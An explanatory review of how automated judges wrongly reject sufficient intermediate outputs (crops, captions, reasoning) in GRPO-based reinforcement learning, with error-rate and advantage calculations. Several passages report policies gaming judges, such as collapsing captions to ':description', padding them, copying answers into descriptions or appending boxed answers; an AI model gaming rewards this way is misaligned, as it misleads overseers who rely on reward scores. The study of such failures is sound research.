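# False rejections by automated judges in reinforcement-learning rewards, and checking such rewards against human judgements of sufficiency

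## Rewards that ask whether an intermediate output is enough

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, each sampled attempt is a rollout, and the score is the reward. When a task has a known answer, as in mathematics or multiple-choice questions, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the policy's final answer with the stored one, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has become a standard stage in building language models that reason before they answer.

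Some rewards also score an intermediate output, which is something the policy produces or gathers before its final answer, such as a description of an image, a crop from it, a set of retrieved passages, a shortened document, or a stretch of reasoning. A second model, the proxy judge, decides whether that output is enough to reach the right answer. It stands in for a person, who would be far too slow. The judge sometimes rejects an output that was enough, and training then discourages something the policy did well.

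Most of these rewards feed into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that grades on a curve. The policy attempts the same question several times, and each rollout's reward r becomes an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Suppose a policy tries one question eight times and gets it right six times. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The update makes the tokens of the right rollouts somewhat more likely and those of the wrong ones much less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards don't differ, so every advantage is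 zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

### Why score anything before the final answer

A reward that checks only the final answer doesn't test how the policy reached it. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two vision-language models that "think with images" by calling a zoom tool and using the crop it returns in their reasoning. They replaced the crops with wrong regions of the same image before the model answered, and found that the crops contributed little to the answers. On V* Bench, a test of finding small targets in large pictures, accuracy fell by 1.05 points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner, and neither drop was statistically significant. Planting a mistake in the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 13.09 and 8.20 points.

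Liu and colleagues blame the reward, which encouraged the policy to produce crops regardless of what they showed. That is plausible, but the swap doesn't prove it. They describe the swap as a diagnostic probe, not strict causal identification, and on an easy question a model that already has the whole image may gain little from a crop.

Text-only reasoning has a similar problem. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 puzzle-like tasks, rewarding only its final answers. They measured the sufficiency of its reasoning by whether another model could settle on an answer from that reasoning alone, and found that sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. Where the trained model's reasoning scored very low on both sufficiency and influence over the answer, training the model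 to answer without reasoning gave about the same accuracy.

Li and colleagues' Language Shortcut Rate is the share of samples in which a model answers correctly after writing an image description from which a second model cannot recover the answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained without any reward on the description, the rate ranged from 3.9 to 12.7 percent across seven benchmarks. If the second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, misreads a sufficient description, that sample also counts as a shortcut. The evidence that intermediate outputs need a judge therefore already includes such a judge's errors.

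### What "sufficient" means

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful definition. The paper is about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and gives them to a model along with the question. It defines a context C as sufficient for a question Q exactly when the information in C makes some A′ a plausible answer to Q. "Plausible" requires fairly little. For example, if the question asks for a birthplace, A′ has to be a place. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

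In their examples, a reader may combine facts but not invent links between them, so "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to tell where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. If the context also says that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it is sufficient.

This definition allows a context to be sufficient even if it is wrong, because Joren and colleagues want to apply it to live queries, which have no reference answer. A document that gives a clear but false birthplace therefore still passes. A training reward needs a stricter definition, since a caption that calls a red frisbee blue supports a definite but false answer to a question about the frisbee's colour. To count as sufficient for a reward, an intermediate output must contain enough *correct* information to answer the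 question without the original source. An accurate caption that never mentions the frisbee would also fail this test.

Relevance is a different property again. Liu and colleagues call crops relevant if they support the policy's answer, whether or not that answer is right. This is stricter than the common usage, which often covers anything on the same topic as the question. If the policy zooms in on the wrong player and reads out the number on his shirt, the crop supports the answer but doesn't help answer the question.

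A sufficient crop also need not be small, since the whole image is sufficient for any question about it. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only sufficiency, the policy's crops grew, sometimes to the full image, and training became unstable. They therefore use a separate reward for minimality, which favours rollouts whose crops use fewer image tokens than the group average.

Whether an intermediate output is enough also depends on who answers from it. The definition doesn't specify a reader, but every test of it needs one. For example, a reader can't get anything out of Ali's train journey without knowing that no railway runs from Texas to Marseille. Changing only the judge also changed the measured result on V* Bench, where GPT-4o could answer from the crops of Liu and colleagues' trained model in 75.9 percent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 70.2 percent.

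A model's success or failure is therefore evidence of whether an output is sufficient, but not proof. Joren and colleagues found that models answer a fair number of questions wrongly even when the context is sufficient, and that strong models answer correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time when the context is insufficient. An output can be enough for a careful person but too little for a particular model, or the other way round. The automated judge is therefore assessed against a person's verdict, which serves as the reference label.

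### Readers and direct raters

One way to automate the verdict is to make a model attempt the question from the intermediate output alone and see whether it succeeds. A proxy judge of this kind is a reader. The sufficiency reward of Liu and colleagues is a clean case:

r_s = 1 if J(V) equals the reference answer, and 0 otherwise

V stands for the crops in a rollout and J for the reader. The policy can call the zoom tool at most six times per rollout. After the rollout, the training code sends the reader the question, the crops and their positions in the original image, but not the full image. The reader during training is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is much larger than the 7-billion-parameter policy. For the final evaluation, it is GPT-4o. The reader's prompt includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the visual information is insufficient, and the policy then receives a reward of zero,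 as it does for a wrong answer.

The verdict then enters the full reward:

r = r_acc + r_format + α · r_s · r_m

The terms r_acc and r_format reward a correct final answer and a well-formed response. The minimality term r_m is the group's average number of image tokens divided by the rollout's number, capped at 2. The product α·r_s·r_m, with α set to 0.5, adds between 0 and 1 to a rollout's reward. A single "no" from the reader reduces this product to 0, however small the crop.

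The run used 80 iterations of 128 questions with eight rollouts each, or roughly 82,000 rollouts, which was too many for people to judge. Training with this reward produced crops from which GPT-4o could answer 75.9 percent of the time on V* Bench, compared with 41.0 percent for the baseline, Pixel-Reasoner. Human labels on the same benchmark ranked the systems in the same order. However, Liu and colleagues saw no consistent link between better crops and more correct answers, so the case for the reward rests mostly on having evidence that a person can inspect.

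The alternative is to use a direct rater, a model prompted to judge whether the output is sufficient. Joren and colleagues built one from Gemini 1.5 Pro with a prompt based on their definition, and checked it against a small set of human-labelled cases. Its input is the question and the context, without a reference answer. They used it to analyse retrieval systems, and used another rater that needs less compute to help decide when a system should decline to answer, but they used neither as a training reward.

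Scoring a reader's answer requires a reference answer, and the score depends on the reader's ability and luck as well as the quality of the output. A blind guess among four options, for example, is right a quarter of the time. A direct rater needs no reference answer, but its "yes" is not checked against anything outside the model.

Captioning experiments show how optimisation can exploit a judge that rates outputs directly. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained caption writers against two such judges. One gave higher scores to short captions, and the policy's output shrank to just the string ":description". The other gave higher scores to long captions, and the policy learned to pad them with passages unrelated to the image. Those judges rated general quality, so applying the result to judges of sufficiency is an inference, but it's hard to see why the narrower question would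 protect a judge from a policy trained against it.

### The same idea in captions, compressed contexts and reasoning

Xing and colleagues' own reward instead relies on a text-only reader model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which gets the caption and a multiple-choice question about the image. The caption's reward is the reader's average accuracy over several such draws, with the answer options reshuffled each time, so it is a fraction rather than a yes or no. They kept only questions that a vision model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, which limits how often the reader can answer from general knowledge. When a language model answered benchmark questions from the captions alone, the policy trained with this reward averaged 48.3 percent, against 42.5 and 38.4 for the policies trained on outright ratings.

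*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends this to video. It adds a small reward for well-formed timestamps in chronological order and a length reward that stays at its full value up to 2,048 tokens, then falls to zero at 3,072. The length reward is there because a caption that mentions everything covers every question, which is the same problem as with the full-image crop.

Li and colleagues use the policy as its own judge, which avoids hosting a second model. The policy first describes the image, then reasons, then answers. The same model is then given the question and its own description, without the image, and the description earns a reward of 1 if the model still reaches the reference answer. The description and the answer have separate advantages, so a bad answer does not penalize a good description. However, the standard of sufficiency depends on how well the policy can use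 a description, which changes during training.

For long documents, *Thinking as Compression* (2026) trains a model to write a reasoning trace a quarter or an eighth as long as the source. A frozen answer model then answers the question from the trace alone. The reward is the higher of exact match and F1, a score for word overlap with the reference answer, multiplied by a term for keeping to the length budget, so partial credit is possible. Any trace caught using a shortcut, such as disclosing the answer directly, scores zero. A trace that states the right answer is still sufficient, so anyone who compares this reward with human labels has to separate these deliberate zeros from the answer model's mistakes.

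The measure used by Yu and colleagues differs most from the running example. They remove the answer from the reasoning and show the rest to a verifier, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. If the verifier gives the same answer both times, the reasoning scores 1. The score doesn't use the reference answer, so reasoning that leads to the same wrong answer both times passes. Reasoning that would be sufficient alongside the question can fail because it doesn't restate the question. When Yu and colleagues added the measure to the ordinary reward for correct answers, scores on it rose during training and accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could cheat by copying the question into its reasoning, so they rescored the traces with paraphrases of the question removed, and the gains persisted.

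### Four outcomes and their rates

Some papers in this area use "oracle" to mean the automated judge, since training treats its verdict as final, while others use it to mean the truth, which the judge can only estimate. Joren and colleagues are closer to the second usage when they write of oracle documents, the sources that a dataset's makers selected as supporting the answer, though they note that even these don't always contain it. Calling the model the "proxy judge" and the person's verdict the "human reference label" avoids the ambiguity.

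Comparing the reward's verdicts with human judgements of sufficiency gives a table with four cells. The counts below are invented for a batch of 1,000 intermediate outputs. A graded reward, such as caption accuracy, needs a cut-off before it fits the table.

| | Person: sufficient | Person: insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy judge accepts** | true positive: 510 | false positive: 40 |
| **Proxy judge rejects** | false negative: 90 | true negative: 360 |

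The false-negative rate is the share of sufficient outputs that the judge rejects, here 90 of 600, or 15 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of insufficient outputs that it accepts, here 40 of 400, or 10 percent. Youden's J is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, or 0.75. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

The false omission rate is the share of the judge's rejections that are wrong. Here it is 90 of 450, or 20 percent. Unlike the false-negative rate, it depends on how good the policy already is. Suppose training works and 900 of the next 1,000 outputs are sufficient, while the judge's two error rates stay the same. The judge now rejects 135 sufficient outputs and 90 insufficient ones. Its false-negative rate is still 15 percent, but 60 percent of its rejections are wrong.

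## Why a proxy judge rejects sufficient outputs

When a reader is the judge, a sufficient output is rewarded only if the reader works out the right answer, the matching program recognises that answer, and the answer stored in the dataset is correct. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is zero, the same as for an output that lacks the needed information. A direct rater has no answer to match, so it avoids matching errors and wrong stored answers, but it can still misjudge the output.

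Most measurements of these failures come from checkers of final answers, largely in mathematics. The error rates of matching programs probably apply fairly well to judging captions, crops or retrieved passages, because the program does the same job in both settings. Applying the other results to these outputs is an inference.

### Reasoning that the reader can't do

An output can contain all the necessary information and still leave hard work to the reader. In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model gets a picture of a graph with seven to nine nodes and has to colour the nodes with as few colours as possible, so that no two connected nodes share a colour. A list of the graph's edges contains everything the picture contributes, so it is sufficient by construction. A 2-billion-parameter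 model that they had already trained on the task with reinforcement learning solved only 31 percent of the items when given the correct list along with the picture. The scoring program accepts any valid colouring, so a mismatch with a stored answer can't explain the failures.

If this model served as the reader, about two-thirds of perfect descriptions would receive no reward. This is an inference, because the reader would see only the list, not the picture.

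Researchers can use the same set-up to test the reader by giving it outputs known to be sufficient and scoring its answers by hand or with a program that accepts every correct form. Any remaining failures are due to the reader. The prompt can add to them. Liu and colleagues tell their training-time reader to answer "as briefly as possible", which may leave it little room to work out how objects in two crops relate to each other.

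### Right answers that don't match

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a rule-based checker rejected a correct answer because it was not written as a fraction. The problem was to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, when each has it with probability 1/5. The stored answer is 448/15625, and the model answered 0.028672, which is exactly the same number.

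Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, isolates this cause without human labelling. The test rewrites a stored answer in a way that cannot change its meaning and gives both versions to the checker, so every rejection is a false negative. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of such rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9 percent of them. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures. For example, adding a full stop to an accepted expression could cause the checker to reject it.

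These percentages are not false-negative rates for training, since models don't produce the rewrites in equal proportions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on real responses, rule-based checkers recognise on average 86 to 93 percent of correct mathematical answers but only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers to general science questions. It also cites an audit by Xu and colleagues in which 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, which is a false omission rate rather than a false-negative rate because it is a share of rejected responses, not of correct ones.

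Xin also distinguishes rejections from crashes. One checker returned no verdict on 12.7 percent of the rewrites and judged the rest correctly. If the training code scores a crash as zero, the policy gets the same penalty as for a wrong answer.

The same test works for a sufficiency reward, with the matcher receiving the reader's answer instead of the policy's. Xing and colleagues largely avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions, where exact matching is enough.

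### Wrong answers in the dataset

If a caption correctly says the frisbee is red but the stored answer is blue, the reader answers "red" and the caption gets zero. A stronger reader doesn't help, because it will answer "red" more reliably.

The share of wrong reference answers varies a lot between datasets. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong, and that 62 percent of a sample of questions asking a model to write database queries have annotation errors. Neither figure helps much in estimating the share for a new set of image questions.

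To test for it, a person answers the question from the complete source without seeing the stored answer, and someone then examines any disagreement between the two answers. Starting with questions on which several strong models, given the complete source, agree with each other but not with the dataset saves work. Their agreement is only a reason to check the stored answer, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report one estimate that nine leading models acting as judges are equivalent to about two independent votes.

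### Abstentions, bad luck and unfamiliar forms

An overcautious judge will use the "I don't know" option in Liu and colleagues' prompt even when a person could have answered. Their robustness checks suggest how sensitive the verdict is to the instructions. GPT-4o judged 41 percent of Pixel-Reasoner's sets of crops on V* Bench sufficient with the original prompt and 51 percent with an alternative. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the "I don't know" option. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, to 0.2 also changed the figure by as much. The higher figure wasn't more accurate, since people judged only 44 percent of the same sets sufficient. With the alternative prompt, GPT-4o must therefore have accepted some sets that people judged insufficient.

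A cleaner test is to run the reader twice on the same outputs, changing only whether it may answer "I don't know", and then check its forced answers in the cases where it first abstained. Suppose it abstained on 100 questions with four answer options each, and got 60 right when it had to answer. If it always answers correctly from sufficient outputs and guesses at random on the others, about 47 of the 100 outputs were sufficient.

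A model that samples its answers can also, by chance, succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Wu and colleagues used graph colouring and Sudoku to measure the correlation between a reader-based reward and whether a description was exactly right. It was between 0.32 and 0.47 with one attempt per description, and between 0.66 and 0.71 with the average of four. The size of this rise suggests that chance caused much of the disagreement, although exactly right is a stricter standard than sufficient, since a missing edge sometimes makes no difference to the colouring.

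Repeating the attempt on rejected outputs distinguishes those that pass sometimes, say three times in ten, from those that never pass, which have a different problem. Taking a majority vote, as Liu and colleagues do over five judgements in their evaluation, helps only when the reader usually succeeds. The vote cuts the false-negative rate from 30 to 16 percent if the reader succeeds on a sufficient output 70 percent of the time, but raises it from 69 to 82 percent if the reader succeeds 31 percent of the time. Averaging the results, as Xing and colleagues do, at least keeps the partial credit.

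An output's form can cause a rejection even when its content is fine. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) simulate checkers that reject correct final answers because the response contains a common LaTeX marker for displayed formulas or, as a deliberately extreme case, because it is in English. The experimenters built these errors in, but by analogy, a reader might have trouble with a caption formatted as a table or with unfamiliar coordinates. The example box in Liu and colleagues' evaluation prompt has the coordinates 10, 20, 100 and 200, while the one in their training prompt has 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A reader that handles one convention better than the other could misjudge questions about location.

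Xin's method suggests testing the judge here too, by changing an output's form but not its content and seeing whether the verdict changes. Shuffling a list of edges keeps the content the same, but a person has to confirm that a paraphrased caption hasn't lost or added anything.

### CoverSynth and the full-source control

These tests are necessary because a reader's failure on its own is ambiguous, even if the reader is strong and people chose the evidence. In *CoverSynth*, Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026) present a system that writes questions for testing document search. To check the questions' quality, they gave Claude Opus 5 only the passages that answer each question according to the dataset, and measured how often it answered correctly. They ran the same check on existing sets of human-written questions. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 61% of the questions in TechQA, which uses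 IBM support notes, 64% in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, which uses company documents, and 90% in RepLiQA, which uses fictional prose.

The 39 percent failure rate on TechQA could come from insufficient passages, from false negatives by Opus 5, or from both. An annotator might, for example, have marked the sentence with the fix and left out the heading that names the product version. But the failure rate would be the same if every passage were sufficient and Opus 5 had a false-negative rate of 39 percent. Sharma and colleagues warn that the result depends on the reader and on the size of the passages, and that it doesn't estimate annotation error. They also don't explain how they graded the answers, so some of the failures could be matching errors.

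The questions that CoverSynth generated have the same problem. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as a direct rater and had to approve a question's supporting quotes as sufficient before the question could enter the set. Opus 5, acting as a reader, then answered 72 percent of the generated TechQA questions from the approved quotes. The rater and the reader therefore disagreed on the other 28 percent, and the data don't show which was right.

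A full-source control would do much to separate the explanations. It gives the reader the same question with the complete source, and applies the same matcher and reference answer. If the reader still fails, its rejection of the intermediate output is weak evidence that the output was insufficient. If the reader had answered 95 percent of the TechQA questions from the whole support notes, most of its failures on the marked passages would suggest missing context. At 65 percent, the passages would explain few of the failures. Sharma and colleagues report no such control.

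The complete source is sufficient for any answerable question, so the rate at which the reader fails when given it is a false-negative rate that can be measured without sufficiency labels. A third run, with no source, shows whether the reader needed the evidence.

| No source | Intermediate output | Full source | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | right | The output probably lacks something |
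| wrong | wrong | wrong | Little: the reader, matcher or reference may be at fault |
| wrong | right | right | The output is probably sufficient |
| right | right | right | Little: the reader may not have needed the output |

The full-source control has a weakness with crops and summaries, which are meant to make the source easier to use. A reader may miss a tiny object in a huge image but see it easily in a good crop. Failure on the full source is therefore a reason to distrust the reader, but it doesn't prove that the reader would fail on every sufficient output.

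A text-only reader can't see the image, so Xing and colleagues' filter for training questions runs both controls, with and without the image, on a vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The filter also removes many bad reference answers. However, a different model reads the captions during training, so the filter doesn't show that this reader can do the remaining reasoning. A larger model from the same family as Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote the questions and reference answers, so the filter would miss a misreading that the two models share.

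### How the causes combine

If the causes are independent, and any one of them is enough for a rejection, the false-negative rate of a reader is:

false-negative rate = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Here a is the chance that the reader fails to reach the right answer from a sufficient output, b is the chance that the matcher rejects a right answer, and c is the chance that the reference answer is wrong. Needless abstentions, unlucky draws and trouble with unfamiliar forms all count towards a. With a reader failure of 0.15, a matcher failure of 0.10 and a bad-reference rate of 0.03:

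1 − 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 0.26

The reward rejects about a quarter of sufficient outputs, although no single component fails more than 15 percent of the time. This is slightly below the sum of the components' failure rates, 28 percent, because two components fail on some outputs. A perfect matcher would lower the rejection rate to about 18 percent, a perfect reader to 13 percent, and a perfect set of reference answers only to 24 percent.

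Independence is doubtful, because a hard question is likely both to need more reasoning and to have an answer that is difficult to match. Gupta and Joshi describe a final-answer verifier that rejected 49.0 percent of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent in the easiest. Suppose that half the questions are easy, with a and b both at 0.02, and half are hard, with a at 0.28 and b at 0.18. The averages are still 0.15 and 0.10, and the overall rate from the formula barely changes, at 25 percent, but the rate is 7 percent on the easy questions and 43 percent on the hard ones. Measuring only the average would hide this difference, which matters because the policy usually has most to learn from hard questions.

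The formula doesn't apply to a direct rater, whose false-negative rate has to be measured directly. Wu and colleagues use one for real-world images. It receives the image, the question and the policy's description, and answers "yes" or "no". If it misreads a small detail in the image, it may reject an accurate description, an error that a reader without the image couldn't make.

### Errors in the other direction

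Most ways of reducing false negatives make the judge more lenient, so they risk false positives. For example, suppose the reader always answers "I don't know" when an output is insufficient. If it must instead choose among four options, it will be right a quarter of the time, and the false-positive rate will rise from 0 to 0.25. With a false-negative rate of 0.26, Youden's J is 0.74 before the change, so forced answers would have to lower the false-negative rate to 0.01 just to keep J the same. Taking a majority vote over five independent attempts reduces the effect of lucky guesses, letting only about 10 percent of insufficient outputs through.

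A stronger reader has more prior knowledge, so it may fill a gap in the output from memory. The run without a source tests for this. Sharma and colleagues used a similar probe, replacing the evidence with three similar-looking passages. Opus 5 still answered 4 percent of the human TechQA questions that it had got right from the real evidence. On generated questions about legal documents, it answered 32 percent. The legal result may not reflect prior knowledge, because near-identical text recurs across the clients in that collection and a replacement passage may have contained the answer.

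Another of their probes removes one piece of evidence at a time. On the generated sets, 49 to 67 percent of removals made the reader fail. In the remaining cases, the removed piece was redundant or the reader could do without it. For human questions with a single marked passage, Sharma and colleagues treat the score as trivially 100 percent. This assumes that Opus 5 can't answer without evidence, which only a run without a source could confirm.

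Loosening the matcher has similar risks. One checker that Xin tested accepts numbers within 0.01 percent of the reference. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Replacing the rules with a language model may not help. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a strict script that rejected correct answers because of their boxing or punctuation, and a model judge, OpenAI's o3, that gave credit for partly correct sets of numbers. On 500 mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues counted 52 wrongful rejections and no wrongful acceptances by a rule-based checker, and 81 wrongful rejections and 168 wrongful acceptances by a language model.

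Copied answers are harder to classify. A policy that can write text may put its final answer into the description, so the reader only has to repeat it. If the answer is right, the output is still sufficient, but the reward no longer encourages the policy to describe the image. The deliberate zeros in *Thinking as Compression* guard against this. A simple test is to remove the answer from the output and run the reader again, but this can create new false negatives. If the question is about the frisbee's colour, for example, deleting "red" also deletes the evidence.

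## How a false rejection becomes a penalty

A reward that gives 1 to accepted outputs and 0 to rejected ones is never negative, but it can still make the policy less likely to repeat good behaviour. GRPO compares each rollout's reward with its group's average, so a rollout that receives 0 is penalised whenever another rollout in the group receives 1.

Suppose a policy writes eight descriptions of an image, four of them sufficient, and the judge's verdict is the whole reward. If the judge makes no mistakes, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the sufficient descriptions have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If the judge wrongly rejects one of the sufficient descriptions, the mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. The three accepted descriptions then have an advantage of +1.29, and the wrongly rejected one has −0.77, the same as the four insufficient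 descriptions, so the update penalizes it as if it had left out the answer.

The mistake also changes the other seven advantages. Training encourages the three accepted descriptions too strongly and discourages the four bad ones too weakly. If the accepted three share a feature that the rejected one lacks, such as length, training pushes the policy towards that feature.

With k outputs accepted out of G, the advantages are:

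accepted: +√((G − k) / k)

rejected: −√(k / (G − k))

| Accepted, out of eight | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A false rejection therefore penalizes a rollout more heavily as the policy improves. When all eight outputs are sufficient, a perfect judge leaves every advantage at zero, but a single false rejection gives the rejected rollout an advantage of −2.65. With a false-negative rate of 15 percent and independent errors, about 73 percent of such groups contain at least one false rejection. On questions the policy has already mastered, all of the training signal then comes from the judge's mistakes.

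On hard questions, a false rejection can instead remove the training signal. If only one output in eight is sufficient and the judge grades all eight correctly, that output gets an advantage of +2.65. If the judge rejects it, all eight rewards are zero, and so are all eight advantages. Training then neither reinforces nor discourages the sufficient output, and the policy may need many more samples to produce another.

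Groups with equal rewards are common even without judge error. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a rollout earns the reward and G is the group size. In one run on grade-school mathematics with groups of four, 69 percent of 800 logged groups had equal rewards, most of them because every answer was marked wrong. False negatives add to that share. If 20 percent of a policy's outputs are sufficient, 17 percent of groups of eight contain no sufficient output. With a false-negative rate of 30 percent and no false positives, the judge accepts no output in 30 percent of groups.

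The policy can still change when all the rewards in a group are equal. Xin (2026) points out in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* that GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, a term that pulls the policy towards a reference model, and that this pull continues when every advantage is zero. A false rejection that removes a group's reward signal can therefore let the policy drift back towards its earlier behaviour.

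### The average effect of uniform error

Single groups exaggerate the damage, because the judge will accept most sufficient outputs of the same kind on other occasions. The average depends on the false-negative rate f and the false-positive rate g. A sufficient output earns 1 − f on average and an insufficient one earns g, so the expected gap between them is:

(1 − f) − g = J

This is Youden's J, which is 0.75 for the invented judge with error rates of 15 and 10 percent.

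El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, follow this gap through the rest of the calculation. If a share p of the outputs is sufficient, the expected mean reward is g + J·p. Subtracting it leaves:

sufficient: J · (1 − p)

insufficient: −J · p

With a perfect judge, the expected advantage is 1 − p for a sufficient output and −p for an insufficient one. Some training methods subtract the mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. In these methods, uniform error multiplies the expected update by exactly J. If 60 percent of outputs are sufficient and J is 0.75, the expected advantages shrink from +0.40 and −0.60 to +0.30 and −0.45. Their signs stay the same as long as J is above zero.

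Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor, the ratio of the true rewards' standard deviation to that of the judge's rewards. If the judge makes only false negatives, the two factors combine to:

√((1 − f)(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − f)p))

With f at 15 percent, the update keeps 91 percent of its strength when a tenth of outputs are sufficient, 86 percent when half are, and 60 percent when nine-tenths are. The loss is largest when nearly every output is sufficient because the true rewards then barely vary. False rejections add variation, and the division scales down the useful signal along with the noise.

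Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use the same gap to predict the course of training. In their model, the policy improves if J is positive, makes no systematic progress if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. They conclude that uniform error changes the speed of learning but not its end result, and they estimate that training with J at 0.5 takes about twice as many steps.

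That estimate looks optimistic for false negatives late in training. By Rad and colleagues' own formulas, the share of bad outputs after t training steps eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if the judge makes no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if it makes any. Cutting that share to a hundredth then takes ten times as many steps without false negatives and a hundred times as many with them.

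The claim about where training ends up also assumes that the policy is free to move away from the reference model. With a KL penalty, training settles where the pull towards the reference model balances the reward. A smaller J weakens the reward, so the policy settles at a lower success rate. Rad et al. and El Mansouri et al. both derive this result. Longer training with a KL penalty therefore doesn't make up for a poor judge.

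These derivations concern final answers, but applying them to sufficiency is a fairly safe inference, because the only property of an answer they use is whether it is truly right or wrong, and the verdict is just yes or no. It's much less safe to assume, as they do, that every sufficient output for a question has the same chance of rejection.

### Errors that depend on the question or the output

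Because GRPO compares outputs within a group, it matters whether the judge's errors vary between questions or between outputs for the same question. Suppose a judge rejects every sufficient output on a quarter of the questions and none on the rest, giving a false-negative rate of 25 percent. If it makes no false positives, all outputs in an affected group get the same reward. The policy learns nothing from those questions, but no good output gets a negative advantage. If the judge instead rejects a random quarter of sufficient outputs across all questions, a group with four sufficient outputs contains one false penalty on average, though the policy can still learn from almost every question.

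Real errors within a group seem to be partly correlated. Xin sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors in the same group. By the standard formula for clustered samples, eight such errors carry about as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. Averaging over the group therefore cancels much less error than its size suggests. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

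Part of this may reflect hard questions, as Xin says, because a checker can err independently on each answer and still err more often on some questions than on others. Xin also recomputed the advantages under four rule-based checker configurations. Between any two configurations, the sign of at least one advantage differed in at most 0.83 percent of groups. This suggests that the choice between those configurations matters little, but the comparison can't detect correct answers that all four reject.

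The worst errors depend on a feature of the output that the policy can change. Suppose a policy can describe an image tersely or verbosely, and either description is sufficient. The reward subtracts 0.2 from verbose descriptions to save tokens. The judge rejects 40 percent of the terse descriptions, perhaps because its reader needs things spelled out, and 10 percent of the verbose ones.

| | True reward | Expected reward with this judge | Expected reward if the judge rejects 25% of each |
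|---|---|---|---|
| **Terse** | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| **Verbose** | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.55 |

This judge reverses the true ranking, which favours terse descriptions. If the policy writes equal numbers of terse and longer descriptions, the judge's overall false-negative rate is 25 percent. A judge that spread the same number of errors evenly across the two kinds would preserve both the ranking and the gap of 0.2. The ranking reverses whenever the difference between the two false-negative rates, here 0.3, exceeds the length penalty.

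In a group of four terse and four verbose descriptions, a perfect judge would give the terse ones an advantage of +1 and the verbose ones −1. The uneven judge gives the terse ones about −0.12 on average and the verbose ones about +0.12. This effect is small but consistent, so more rollouts only make the policy more certain to move towards verbosity.

With no false positives, J is 0.75 in this example, which looks good. As the policy moves towards verbose descriptions, the overall false-negative rate falls from 25 towards 10 percent, and J rises towards 0.9. These figures improve because the policy produces fewer of the outputs that the judge wrongly rejects. The judge hasn't changed, but someone who monitored only these figures would think it was getting better.

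Gupta and Joshi similarly describe policies that learn to work around false negatives, for example by appending a boxed answer to satisfy a checker. They also note that no analysis like Rad and colleagues' exists yet for errors that depend on the response. J therefore predicts the direction of training only when error rates are similar enough across responses, which an average over all outputs doesn't show.

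### Penalties charged at every check

The number of checks can vary as well. Suppose a policy gathers evidence in steps, the judge checks each step, and the reward loses a weight w for every rejection. If all the steps are good, then:

expected false penalty = w × f × n

Here n is the number of checks. The formula assumes the same false-negative rate at every step. It holds even if the errors at different steps are correlated, because expected values add regardless.

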